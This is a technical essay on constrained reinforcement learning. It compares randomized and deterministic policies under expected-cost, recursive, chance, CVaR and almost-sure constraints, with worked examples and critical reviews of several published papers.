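The argument works for several budgets at once, and for chance constraints as well as expected costs. It assumes, though, that the goal is a high average reward and that the reward doesn't depend on being unpredictable. A security robot, for example, could benefit from choosing at random among routes that all meet the budget, because burglars would find it harder to predict where it will be.

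The same reasoning applies to cost. If a mixture meets a single budget on average, at least one of its policies must meet it, since otherwise the average would be too high. The agent can always use that policy instead. With two budgets, there may be no policy in the mixture that meets both. For example, a fair coin flip between a policy with costs of 2 and 0 and a policy with costs of 0 and 2 meets two budgets of 1 on average, although each policy alone exceeds one of them.

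The proof assumes a given list of components. That is reasonable for a mixed policy, but different lists can produce the same behaviour as a stationary randomized policy. For example, the coin policy on the chain behaves exactly like an agent that draws in advance the number of times it will choose left, and about a third of those draws exceed the budget of 5. An operator who wants to check such a policy after each draw has to keep checking during the run.

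### Checking at every history

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) proposes a constraint that does this. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent can't observe the state directly. It gets noisy observations and maintains a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. A constrained POMDP adds a budget for the expected total cost.

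In their example, a rover has to get through a cave by one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks would do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B has no rocks. The budget is 5 units of expected damage, and the rover's sensor identifies the terrain correctly 80% of the time.

If the sensor indicates rocks in tunnel A, the probability of rocks rises to 80% and the expected damage rises to 8, well above the budget. The optimal policy enters the tunnel anyway. If the sensor indicates clear ground, the expected damage is 2. The two readings are equally likely, so the expected damage averages 5.

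In Ho and colleagues' simplified version of the problem, always choosing tunnel A gives an expected reward of 12, and choosing tunnel B at the start gives 10. Both policies have an expected cost of 5, so always choosing A is optimal. But in half of the runs, that policy leads the agent to break the limit knowingly, even though another action within the limit is available. Ho and colleagues call this *stochastic self-destruction*.

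The rover makes no random choice here, but its sensor reading has the same effect as a coin flip, much as the wind did for the driver. Ho and colleagues therefore point out that restricting the agent to deterministic policies doesn't solve the problem.

The example also shows that an optimal plan can be inconsistent over time. A planner that started afresh after the bad reading, with the same budget of 5, would abandon the original plan and choose tunnel B. In an ordinary MDP, the remainder of an optimal plan is optimal for whatever situation the agent has reached. This property, Bellman's principle of optimality, lets a planner work backwards from the last step and settle each situation separately. In the cave, by contrast, whether the rover may enter tunnel A after a bad reading depends on how much damage it would have risked after a good one.

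Researchers had already noticed this in problems where the agent observes the state. Ho and colleagues credit a 1996 paper by Moshe Haviv, *On constrained Markov decision processes*, with discussing the failure and proposing constraints on each possible run as a remedy. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2015) also cites an example in which Bellman's principle fails under constraints.

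El Chamie and Açıkmeşe study constraints that apply at every time step. In one of their examples, several vehicles search a disaster area, and safety rules limit the probability that a vehicle is in a given region at any moment. Each probability is an average over everything that could have happened since the start, so the limits don't check each run separately. A vehicle that often enters a forbidden region can still be offset by one that never does, and the best policy may still have to randomize. With a large group of vehicles, the operator may want this kind of limit because it controls how crowded each region is.

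Ho and colleagues instead make the check depend on what has actually happened. Let $h_t$ be the history of actions and observations up to step $t$, $W(h_t)$ the expected cost up to that point given the history, and $V_C^\pi(h_t)$ the expected cost still to come under policy $\pi$. Their recursive constraint is

$$W(h_t)+\gamma^t\, V_C^\pi(h_t)\le \xi \quad\text{for every history } h_t \text{ that the policy can reach.}$$

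At $t=0$ this is the ordinary expected-cost constraint. To apply it later, the agent tracks a budget-augmented state, which combines its belief with the permitted cost that remains. After each action, it subtracts that action's expected cost from the remainder, then divides the result by $\gamma$ if the problem uses discounting. The rover has incurred no cost when the bad reading arrives, so it has 5 units left, and tunnel A, at 8, is no longer allowed. In the simplified problem, the algorithm then chose B at the start, which lowers the reward from 12 to 10.

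Ho and colleagues prove that, under this constraint, some deterministic policy is optimal as long as at least one policy satisfies the constraint. The proof applies the argument of the previous section at each history. Suppose an optimal policy randomizes between two actions at some history. It is then a mixture of two policies, each of which fixes one of the actions there and otherwise changes nothing. Since the history records which action the agent took, the two policies lead to different later histories. If one of them broke the constraint, it would do so at a history that only it can reach, where the other could not offset the violation. So both must satisfy the constraint, and the agent can use the one with the higher reward. Repeating this wherever the policy randomizes makes it deterministic without lowering the reward.

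Bellman's principle also holds again, for the budget-augmented state, so a planner can work backwards as usual.

However, the recursive constraint is stricter than the check after the draw, because it applies after every random event in the environment as well as after the agent's own draws. If the agent observes the state and knows every cost it incurs, then $W(h_t)$ is the cost so far, and the constraint becomes an almost-sure one that forbids any run from exceeding the budget. For a lander with a failure cost of 1 and a budget of 0.001, it would rule out even the cautious policy, since a single failure costs a thousand times the budget.

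The constraint is milder when the agent is uncertain about the state. After a good reading, the rover may enter tunnel A because the expected damage is 2, even though it will hit rocks one time in five and do 10 units of damage, twice the budget. Ho and colleagues present this as a compromise between averaging over all runs and guarding against the worst case, which they consider too conservative when the state is uncertain. An operator who only wants to stop the agent from meeting the budget by randomizing between policies, and accepts averaging over chance events in the environment, can instead apply the limit to each policy in the draw.

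### How often the ordinary plans break the recursive limit

Ho and colleagues compared the two kinds of constraint on the simplified cave problem, a larger tunnel problem, and versions of two standard test problems, Tiger and RockSample. The table gives the average reward, followed by the share of runs in which the remaining budget fell below zero. The first column of results is for an established algorithm that uses the ordinary expected-cost constraint. The second is for the same algorithm when it replanned at every step with the remaining budget. The third is for their own algorithm, which enforces the recursive constraint.

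| Problem | Expected-cost plan | Same, replanned at every step | Recursive constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| RockSample, smallest | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| RockSample, middle | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| RockSample, largest | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
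| Tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

The ordinary plans mostly met the budget on average, but they broke the recursive limit in at least a third of runs on every problem. Stochastic self-destruction is therefore common in these tests and not peculiar to the cave example.

Replanning is a poor remedy. In the simplified cave, the rover starts on the risky plan for its high reward, then replans after a bad reading and switches to the safer action. Its reward drops to 6.12, when it could have earned 10 by planning for the stricter limit from the start. Ho and colleagues write that replanning lowers the violation rate, but not to zero. Their results include an exception, the smallest RockSample problem, where the rate rose from 51% to 78% and the reward fell by more than four fifths.

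Ho and colleagues describe the rewards under the recursive constraint as competitive. That is fair for the middle RockSample problem, where the loss is about 2%, but on the largest one the loss is nearly 40%. Some of this loss probably comes from the algorithm. When they raised the budget to 1,000, so that it no longer mattered, their algorithm reached a reward of 15.3 on the middle RockSample problem after 1,000 seconds, while a standard solver without constraints reached 24.0. The losses in the table therefore combine the effect of the constraint with the effect of a slow search, and a reader can't separate the two from the figures given.

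### What a ban on mixing costs

A simpler rule forbids the agent to make any random choice. There is then only one component, so checking the budget before the draw is the same as checking it after. By the argument above, the best reward under this rule equals the best reward when every component of a mixture must meet the budget.

Requiring every policy in the draw to meet the budget raises the minimum cost by the duality gap. Ono and colleagues prove this by comparing the Lagrangian dual of the problem with and without mixing. At any penalty rate, a mixture's total of cost and penalty is an average of its components' totals, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Allowing mixtures therefore leaves the dual function and its maximum unchanged.

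With mixing, the attainable points form a convex set. As long as some mixture meets the limit with room to spare, a standard result then says that the best cost equals the maximum of the dual. Without mixing, the best cost exceeds this same maximum by the duality gap $\Delta$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{best cost with mixing}=\text{best deterministic cost}-\Delta .$$

When the cautious component is also the best deterministic policy, the gap equals the Lagrange multiplier times the part of the budget that the cautious policy leaves unused.

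| | Multiplier (cost per percentage point of failure) | Unused budget (percentage points) | Saving from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Grid with obstacles | 19.6 | 1.36 | 26.6 |
| Mars landing | 8.0 | 0.084 | 0.67 |

The product is never smaller than the gap, but it overstates the gap if some other deterministic policy does better than the cautious component. An operator can therefore avoid the lottery by computing the optimal mixture, which is easy, and running only its cautious component. The loss is at most the multiplier times the unused budget, a figure the operator knows before deciding. On Mars it is a tenth of one percent of the drive. In the grid example it is about a fifth of the path length, so it may be worth searching for a better deterministic policy there.

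Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, used a similar rule for a robot exploring unknown terrain. They required that, with at least a chosen probability, the robot could still return to its starting point. The best plan under this constraint usually involved random choices, which sometimes made the robot wander and explore inefficiently. So whenever the plan gave several actions a positive probability, the robot took the safest one. If the average over the plan's actions meets a safety requirement, at least one of those actions must meet it too, so this never made the next step less safe than the plan. They chose this rule for efficiency and did not discuss whether a lottery over risks is acceptable.

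Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Martian terrain. With a required return probability of 98%, the rover reduced the uncertainty in its map by 7,680 units of entropy, a measure of how much remains unknown. At 70%, the reduction was 35,975. A rover without the constraint soon got stuck in a crater and reached only 3,214. These runs show that safe exploration can also be more productive, but they provide little evidence about the rule itself, because Moldovan and Abbeel didn't report a comparison with the randomized plans. The rover also replanned after every step with the full risk allowance restored. Under the recursive constraint, by contrast, risks taken early leave less of the allowance for later.

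### Finding the best deterministic policy

Without randomization, planning under a budget resembles the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag with a weight limit. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. A shortcut in the first room earns a reward of 10 and does 6 units of damage, and a shortcut in the second earns 6 and does 4. The budget allows an average of 2.5 units of damage.

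| Shortcuts taken | Average reward | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Second room only | 3 | 2 |
| First room only | 5 | 3 |
| Both rooms | 8 | 5 |

The best permitted deterministic policy takes only the second shortcut and earns 3. If the robot may randomize, it can take the first shortcut five times out of six, which uses the budget exactly and earns about 4.17. This amounts to putting five sixths of an item in a knapsack. If items can be divided, one can fill a knapsack optimally by adding them in decreasing order of value per unit of weight and cutting the last one to fit, but the problem is NP-hard if items must stay whole.

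*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) shows how to get arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy in reasonable time. The method looks for the lowest cost at which the agent can reach a given reward, rather than the highest reward within the budget.

At each state, the agent carries a demand, the expected reward it still has to earn. It picks an action and assigns a new demand to each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of the new demands is at least the current demand. In the example, the robot can meet a demand of 3 by assigning 0 to the first room and 6 to the second, at a cost of 2. A demand of 5 requires 10 in the first room and 0 in the second, at a cost of 3. The largest demand it can meet within the budget of 2.5 is 3, which is the right answer. Once each room has its own demand, the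 planner can treat the rooms separately, so it can work backwards again.

With many possible next states, there are too many ways to divide a demand among them to check each one. McMahan's algorithm therefore goes through the next states one at a time, as standard methods for the knapsack problem do with items, and rounds the demands to a limited set of values. Rounding demands may slightly reduce the agent's reward, but it avoids rounding costs, which could push the agent over the budget. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision the user asks for.

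The result covers expected-cost constraints, almost-sure constraints and anytime constraints, which require the running total to stay within the budget at every moment. According to McMahan, the question had been open for nearly 25 years for expected-cost constraints. The method handles only one such constraint at a time. Finding a deterministic policy that satisfies two of them is NP-hard. Finding one that satisfies a single chance constraint is also NP-hard, and even approximation is intractable in general. A limit on the probability of a single failure that ends the run, as in the Mars landing, avoids this difficulty because that probability is also an expected cost.

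These algorithms need a complete model of the problem, with a manageable number of states and actions. Robots and vehicles usually have continuous states and actions, and they learn by trial and error. Learning needs some randomness, because an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation may never discover anything better.

In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) let the agent behave randomly during training and switch the randomness off when training ends. They argue that real applications need reliable and traceable behaviour. Their algorithm, C-PG, alternates between improving the policy at the current penalty rates and adjusting those rates according to how far each cost is from its budget. It can add noise either to the agent's action at every step or to the policy's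 parameters once before the run. In the second case, the agent follows the resulting policy to the end, as with a mixed policy.

Switching off the noise changes the expected cost, so a policy that met the budget during training might not meet it in use. Montenegro and colleagues therefore consider only random perturbations around a single deterministic policy, and derive conditions under which this policy approaches the best deterministic one. Their bounds for the noisy policy allow it to exceed the budgets slightly, which the user can avoid by training with slightly smaller budgets.

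They compare this with D-PGPD, a method that Rozada and colleagues published in 2025, which trains a deterministic policy directly and relies on chance events in the environment for exploration. D-PGPD handles only one constraint, and guaranteeing an error of $\epsilon$ requires a number of samples proportional to $\epsilon^{-18}$. Guaranteeing half the error would therefore require about 260,000 times as many samples.

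The convergence proof for C-PG assumes a saddle point, which is a policy and a set of penalty rates that are each optimal given the other. The driver's problem has no saddle point if the only choices are A and B, because the penalty keeps falling under A and rising under B. If a saddle point exists, there is no duality gap among the policies in training, and by the theorem of Ono and colleagues, mixing those policies would not improve the result. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover problems in which giving up the mixture makes the result worse.

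## Chance constraints still permit the mixture

An expected-cost budget limits the average harm, but it does not directly limit how often a run goes badly wrong. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) gives this as a reason to use a chance constraint instead. An operator who dislikes the lottery between a cautious and a dangerous policy can't rely on a chance constraint to rule it out, because the lottery's probability of a bad run is the average of the two policies' probabilities, weighted by how often each is run.

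### Failure probability is an expected cost

Let $F$ be the set of runs that count as failures, and let $\mathbf 1_F$ be a cost of 1 for a run in $F$ and 0 for any other run. The expected value of this cost is the probability of failure. For a mixed policy that draws component $\pi_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$,

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{mix}}[F]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}[\mathbf 1_F]=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbb{P}_{\pi_i}[F].$$

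The failure probability is therefore linear in the mixing weights, just as an expected cost is. Ono and colleagues use this identity to extend their general method to chance constraints, and the two-route problem is a special case. The set $F$ can contain any runs the operator chooses, such as those that enter an unsafe state at some step or those that do more than 5 units of damage in total. In each case, mixing still fills in the convex hull, an optimal mixture under one constraint needs at most two policies, and the saving equals the duality gap.

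Converting a mixed policy into a stationary one doesn't work in general under a chance constraint, since on the chain it changed how often damage exceeded 5 units. The cost $\mathbf 1_F$ depends on the whole run, so it generally isn't a sum of costs for individual states and actions. It becomes one if the state also records whatever the failure depends on, which here is the damage so far. The step that takes the damage past 5 then costs 1, and every other step costs 0.

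### How often a dangerous policy may run

Suppose the cautious policy never fails and the dangerous policy fails with probability $q$, which is above the limit $\delta$. A mixture that picks the dangerous policy with probability $p$ fails with probability $pq$, so the constraint requires

$$p\le \frac{\delta}{q}.$$

| Failure probability of the dangerous policy | Largest share of runs, 1% limit | Largest share of runs, 0.1% limit |
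|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.1% |

If the cautious policy never fails, even a policy that always fails may run with probability up to $\delta$. If the cautious policy fails with probability $q_0 < \delta$ and the dangerous one with probability $q > \delta$, the dangerous policy may run with probability up to $(\delta-q_0)/(q-q_0)$, which is one half in the driver example.

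Lowering $\delta$ reduces how often the dangerous policy runs, but not necessarily the risk when it does. In Ono and colleagues' grid problem, lowering the limit on collision risk from 2% to 1% would cut the dangerous policy's share of runs from 83% to 22%, but the collision risk in those runs would still be 2.28%.

The limit $\delta$ may not affect which dangerous policy the agent prefers. Suppose a candidate fails with probability $q$ and earns $g$ more than a cautious policy that never fails. Mixing it in as often as the constraint allows raises the average reward by $\delta g/q$. If every candidate fails more often than $\delta$, the best is the one with the largest $g/q$, whatever the value of $\delta$.

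For example, a delivery drone must stay out of a closed airspace on at least 99% of its flights. Flying well around the area never fails. Skirting the edge saves 1 minute, but the wind pushes the drone inside 10% of the time. Flying straight through saves 20 minutes and fails every time. The drone can skirt the edge on one flight in ten, for an average saving of 0.1 minutes, or fly straight through on one flight in a hundred, for an average saving of 0.2 minutes. The optimal policy therefore deliberately enters the closed airspace on 1% of flights. If the allowed failure rate falls to 0.1%, the optimal policy still flies straight through on one flight in a thousand.

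This example depends on the drone still making its delivery after it enters the closed area. If a failure ended the run before the agent earned anything, mixing in a policy that always failed would add no reward.

### The constraint ignores how bad a failure is

The chain shows what happens when failures differ in size. Each left action earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. Suppose a run can contain at most 100 left actions, and the operator allows damage to exceed 5 units in at most 10% of runs.

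A run that stays within 5 units earns at most 5, and any other run earns at most 100. The best possible average is therefore $0.9\times5+0.1\times100=14.5$. A mixed policy achieves this average by stopping after 5 lefts in 90% of runs and going left 100 times in the rest. The best deterministic policy that meets the constraint stops after 5 lefts and earns 5.

Under the chance constraint, a lottery earns almost three times as much as the counting policy, whereas it earned no more under an expected-damage budget. Once a run has passed 5 units of damage, further damage doesn't count against the limit, so the agent gains by making its bad runs as long as possible. With a cap of $M$ lefts instead of 100, the best average is $4.5+0.1M$, which grows without bound as $M$ increases.

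Neither a chance constraint nor an expected-cost constraint implies the other in general, although Lu and Yi describe the chance constraint as the stronger requirement. The best mixture on the chain satisfies the chance constraint even though its damage averages 14.5 units. The coin policy averages 5 units but exceeds 5 in a third of its runs.

An operator can enforce a chance constraint by setting a small enough expected-cost budget. By Markov's inequality, nonnegative costs that average at most $\delta d$ exceed $d$ with probability at most $\delta$. This substitute is very cautious on the chain, where it would allow an average of only 0.5 units of damage and therefore a reward of only 0.5.

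Under a chance constraint, restricting the search to stationary policies also lowers the achievable reward, which it did not do under an expected-cost constraint. A stationary policy that goes left with probability $x$ exceeds 5 units with probability $x^6$, so $x$ can be at most about 0.68, which limits the average reward to about 2.1.

Requiring a deterministic policy doesn't reliably prevent the long runs. In the version of the chain where going left does damage with probability 0.6, a deterministic agent could carry on to the cap if its first five lefts all do damage, and otherwise stop at five units of damage. It carries on in $0.6^5\approx7.8\%$ of runs, so it meets the 10% limit. Its average reward is about 15.7, compared with 8.3 for an agent that always stops at five units. The runs that carry on do about 62 units of damage on average.

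A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) does account for the size of failures. At the 10% level, CVaR is the average cost over the worst tenth of runs. The table applies it to the policies on the original chain, where reward equals damage.

| Policy | Average damage | Runs above 5 damage | Average damage in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting policy | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| Coin policy | 5 | about 33% | about 17.6 |
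| Lottery policy (100 lefts in 5% of runs) | 5 | 5% | 50 |
| Mixture of 5 and 100 lefts | 14.5 | 10% | 100 |

If the operator limits CVaR (the average harm over the worst tenth of runs) to 5 units, the mixture exceeds the limit twentyfold and the counting policy becomes optimal. This limit also keeps the average harm over all runs at or below 5 units, because no run outside the worst tenth can do more harm than the average within it.

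A CVaR constraint still permits a lottery when the only cost is a single all-or-nothing failure. If a failure costs 1 and happens with probability $p$ of at most 10%, the worst tenth of runs includes every failure and has an average cost of $p/0.1$. Limiting CVaR to 0.1 is therefore the same as limiting the probability of failure to 1%, so the driver can toss the coin as before.

### Path-planning experiments

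On the grid, mixing shortened the expected path by about a fifth. The mixture took about as long to compute as the deterministic policy (20.5 seconds versus 20.4) because both calculations search over the same penalty on risk.

Ono and colleagues also tested a vehicle that must pass two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. It follows a fixed sequence of 15 control inputs while random disturbances push it off course. The planner minimizes total control effort, subject to a 1% limit on the probability of hitting an obstacle.

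| | Probability of drawing it | Collision risk | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the gap | 30.6% | 2.78% | 3.692 |
| Around the obstacles | 69.4% | 0.21% | 4.175 |
| Mixture | | 1% | 4.027 |
| Best deterministic path | | 1% | 4.105 or 4.175 |

The paper gives two costs for the deterministic path, 4.175 in the text and 4.105 in a figure caption. The caption's value is more plausible, because the path around the obstacles has a cost of 4.175 while using about a fifth of the permitted risk, and a path that uses all of it should have a lower cost. Mixing reduces the cost by 1.9% if the caption is correct, or by 3.5% if the text is.

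Ono and colleagues searched directly for a deterministic path in this problem, which they did not do on the grid, and found one that uses the whole limit. If 4.105 is right, the direct search recovers nearly half of the difference between the cautious path and the mixture. A direct search might also have reduced the saving on the grid.

The planner also overestimates risk in the gap problem. It adds up the collision probabilities for separate steps and obstacles, which by Boole's inequality gives an upper bound on the total risk. The mixture's true risk is somewhat below the stated 1%.

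Ono and colleagues tested the method on 200 random maps, each with four square obstacles placed at random between a fixed start and a fixed goal. Mixing helped on 37 of the maps. The researchers say they could have designed a problem that made the method look better.

### What an optimal policy does after a violation

Schmid and colleagues work out the form of an optimal policy for a system that must, with at least a given probability, stay inside a safe set of states for a fixed number of steps. An agent that has already left the safe set may have reason to act differently from one that hasn't, even if both are now in the same state. Schmid and colleagues therefore add one bit, $b$, to the state. The bit starts at 1, drops to 0 when the agent leaves the safe set, and stays at 0.

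The average final value of the bit is the probability of a safe run. For a given Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the agent minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{total cost}-\lambda\, b_N\big],$$

where $b_N$ is the value of the bit after the last step. This is an ordinary MDP on the enlarged state, so some deterministic policy is optimal. The solution to the constrained problem is a mixture of at most two such policies, even when states and actions are continuous. Schmid and colleagues find the two by bisection on $\lambda$, and each further step halves their bound on the remaining error.

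They also state that two policies are enough for every attainable combination of cost and safety. This is too strong in general, because a combination strictly inside a triangle formed by three isolated policies needs all three. Two policies are still enough for the optimum, because it lies on the edge of the hull.

Schmid and colleagues warn that optimal policies under such constraints can be "controversial" for many applications. The penalty $\lambda$ applies only once. After a violation, the bit stays at 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent minimizes cost from then on without regard for the safe set. When every safe action has a high cost, an action likely to cause a violation may also be optimal.

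One of their examples is a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The goal is to keep it close to a target point for 20 steps while avoiding a restricted area with 90% probability. They compare their policy with an older method, which Ono published with other co-authors in 2015 and which penalizes every step spent in the restricted area. A vehicle that enters the area leaves as fast as possible under the older method, but carries on through under the new one. Both methods achieve 90% safety, but the new one has an average cost of 7,260 instead of 7,580.

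The other example is a fishery. If the stock falls below 13 units of biomass, it almost certainly can't recover, even if all fishing stops. The planner maximizes the catch over 100 time steps while keeping the stock above this level with at least 75% probability. When the stock is already at high risk, the optimal policy is to fish whatever remains. The average catch under this policy is 130.13 units, against 121.69 for a policy computed with a penalty at every step. A regulator who asked for a 75% chance of preserving the stock would probably not expect the planner to fish it to exhaustion in the remaining cases.

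Penalizing every step doesn't solve the problem either. In the fishery, the resulting policy still crashes the stock by design, but only near the end, when few steps remain to penalize. The penalty can also favour the less safe policy. Suppose that over three steps, one policy has a 10% chance of leaving the safe set at the first step and staying outside, and another has a 20% chance of leaving at the last step. The expected penalties are $0.3\lambda$ and $0.2\lambda$. If the policies are otherwise equal, the second scores higher, although it is twice as likely to fail.

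Schmid and colleagues conclude that their formulation suits systems that return to their starting state after each run, run very many times, and have nothing left to protect after a violation. These conditions also help in judging mixtures. A fishery fails the first condition because a collapsed stock does not recover before the next run. A Mars lander has nothing left to protect after a crash, since the crash ends the mission, but a mission with a single lander happens only once.

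### A coin toss in every state

Shen, Jiang and colleagues, in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024), require that at every safe state, not only at the start, the agent has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ of staying safe for the next $T$ steps. They argue that some optimal policy is "flipping-based", meaning that it needs only two candidate actions in each state and chooses between them with a biased coin.

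Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following an optimal policy, and let $P(s,a)$ be the corresponding probability of staying safe for $T$ steps. In each state, the agent chooses two actions and a weight $w$ to solve

$$\max_{a_1,a_2,w}\; wQ(s,a_1)+(1-w)Q(s,a_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad wP(s,a_1)+(1-w)P(s,a_2)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

This is the two-route problem with actions in place of routes. With a single expected-cost budget in a finite CMDP, the agent needs to randomize in at most one state. Here every safe state has its own limit, so the agent may need to randomize in all of them.

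Repeating the check does not stop the agent from randomizing, because it makes each check before the random choice of action. An action that leads straight to a failure can still have probability $\alpha$. Repeated checks do help when a dangerous action first takes the agent to another safe state, because the limit applies again there, after that choice has been made.

The proof appears to have a gap. It changes the policy in one state and checks the constraint only there, but the change can also affect the risk from earlier states. Suppose the first step carries a 5% risk of failure, and in the next state the agent can choose either another 5% risk or a higher-reward action with a 10% risk. If the limit is 10% over two steps, the riskier action meets it when risk is counted from the second state, but the chance of failure from the first state is then 14.5%. Two actions per state may still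 be enough in such problems, but the proof does not establish this.

Shen and colleagues' practical algorithm avoids this difficulty by limiting only the average risk over starting states. It trains deterministic policies for many risk limits, then uses a linear program to choose two policies to mix and their weights. Shen and colleagues prove that the mixture beats every deterministic policy wherever the best deterministic reward is a strictly convex function of the permitted risk. A convex curve bends upwards, so a straight line between two of its points lies above it.

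The linear program averages the rewards and risks of whole policies, which is correct if the agent draws one policy and follows it to the end. In the procedure printed in the paper, the agent instead tosses the coin again at every step. As the chain showed, this can change both averages. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, an agent that keeps switching between them could drive into it.

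They illustrate the gain with a point that moves towards a goal past several dangerous regions. In 1,000 simulated runs, the deterministic policy went around the regions, entered one 17% of the time and earned an average reward of 0.87. The flipping-based policy sometimes crossed between the regions and otherwise took a more careful detour. It had the same 17% failure rate and earned 1.83, more than double (the text wrongly calls this a reduction). The advantage disappeared when the failure limit was about 22%, because the deterministic policy could then cross between the regions every time. If crossing failed about 22% of the time and the detour never did, the $\delta/q$ bound would allow a crossing in up to 77% of runs.

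Shen and colleagues also tested the method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, with several existing learning algorithms. These tests limited the expected cost instead of the failure probability, although the two rose together roughly linearly. Mixing raised the reward only in ranges of cost limits where the algorithm's reward curve was convex.

Those convex stretches may reflect the algorithms more than the tasks. Under an expected discounted cost, some stationary randomized policy always matches a mixture's average reward and cost, so the best reward curve for such policies can't have a strictly convex stretch. A convex stretch suggests that training failed to find the better policy or that the network couldn't represent it. These tools train randomized policies that draw actions from a single bell curve, which can't concentrate on two widely separated actions. Shen and colleagues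 note that the size of the improvement depends on how well the original algorithm performs.

### Certifying the failure probability from data

Lu and Yi consider an agent that has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. They require the discounted total cost to exceed a threshold $d$ with probability at most $\delta$, and they let the policy depend on the budget-augmented state. For a given policy, let $q(s,b,h)$ be the probability that the budget runs out by the end of the run, given state $s$, remaining budget $b$ and step $h$. If the policy takes action $a$ and this uses up an amount $w$ of the budget, then

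$$q(s,b,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;q(s',\,b-w,\,h+1).$$

At the end of the run, $q$ is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise, so the agent can work backwards from there. Lu and Yi round costs up and the starting budget down so that rounding can't hide a violation. At each step, they use the least favourable transition probabilities consistent with the samples. The result is an upper bound on the failure probability, which they call a Bellman distributional certificate.

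With high probability, one set of samples gives valid certificates for all the deterministic policies in the search at once. Without this guarantee, an agent that tries many policies on the same data may select one that looks safe only by luck. The number of samples needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and $1/\rho^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward and $\rho$ is the safety margin of the policies with which the method is compared. Lu and Yi prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. They assume a known bound on the number of possible next states and a planner that can solve the remaining optimization problem, which they show is NP-hard in general.

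The certificate bounds the probability of exceeding the budget but not the size of the excess. Once the agent exceeds the budget, the calculation assigns the same failure value whether the excess is 1 unit or 95. The long runs on the chain would therefore pass as long as they were rare enough.

This guarantee covers only deterministic policies, so it leaves out any reward the agent could gain by mixing. A second algorithm trains randomized policies and accepts one only if it fails rarely enough in fresh runs. This test averages over the policy's random choices, so it assesses the risk before a particular action is drawn and would not reject a policy for taking a dangerous action with a small probability. The algorithm aims only for a local optimum.

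Lu and Yi tested the first algorithm on a simulated power network in which a battery charges or discharges to relieve overloaded lines. The total overload may exceed 0.3 in at most 15% of runs. They compared the algorithm with a method that draws one policy at the start of each run and has an expected-cost budget of 0.045 (15% of 0.3).

With 5,000 samples for each state and action, their algorithm found the best deterministic policy, which has a return of 4.464, in all 60 trials. The mixing method produced no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. Even with exact knowledge of the network, the mixing method's best return was 4.455, about 0.2% lower.

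The two methods had different limits, so this result does not show that deterministic policies do better than mixtures under a chance constraint. The mixing method had to satisfy the budget from Markov's inequality, which excludes many policies that exceed the threshold in fewer than 15% of runs. If both methods had been subject to the chance constraint itself, the best mixture would have earned at least 4.464, since a mixture can give one policy a probability of 1.

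## Almost-sure constraints exclude unsafe components

Lowering the risk bound of a chance constraint makes dangerous runs rarer, and a bound of zero rules out any policy that could fail. The constraint is then almost-sure, so cautious runs can't offset dangerous ones.

To prove this, let $C$ be the total cost of a run and $\xi$ the threshold. If the agent draws component $\pi_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, then

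$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{mix}}[C>\xi]=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbb{P}_{\pi_i}[C>\xi].$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. A mixed policy therefore stays within the threshold with probability one exactly when every component the agent might draw does too. This holds however small a component's weight is. If the agent draws a component once in a billion runs, and that component exceeds the threshold half of the time, the mixture still exceeds it with a probability of one in two billion.

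The checks before and after the draw therefore always agree, so drawing at random can't beat running the best component every time.

The same reasoning applies to chance events in the environment. In the cave problem, the recursive constraint lets the rover enter tunnel A after a good sensor reading, but an almost-sure threshold of 5 forbids it, because the rover could still hit rocks and do 10 units of damage.

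### Remembering the damage

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show how to turn any randomized policy that satisfies an almost-sure constraint into a deterministic one that earns at least as much. Wherever the original policy randomizes among several actions, the new policy takes the one with the highest expected future reward. The original policy chose each of these actions with positive probability, so none of them can lead to a violation.

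The resulting policy may depend on the whole history, but the agent can do equally well with much less memory. If two histories lead to the same state with the same amount of permitted damage left, the same future plans are safe after both, and any given plan has the same expected future reward, so the agent can follow the same plan in both cases. A deterministic policy on the budget-augmented state is therefore enough (if runs have a fixed length, the state must also include the step number).

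This holds when the almost-sure constraint is the only one. If the operator also limits average fuel use, the agent may have to randomize to use the fuel budget fully, but each component policy must still keep damage within the threshold.

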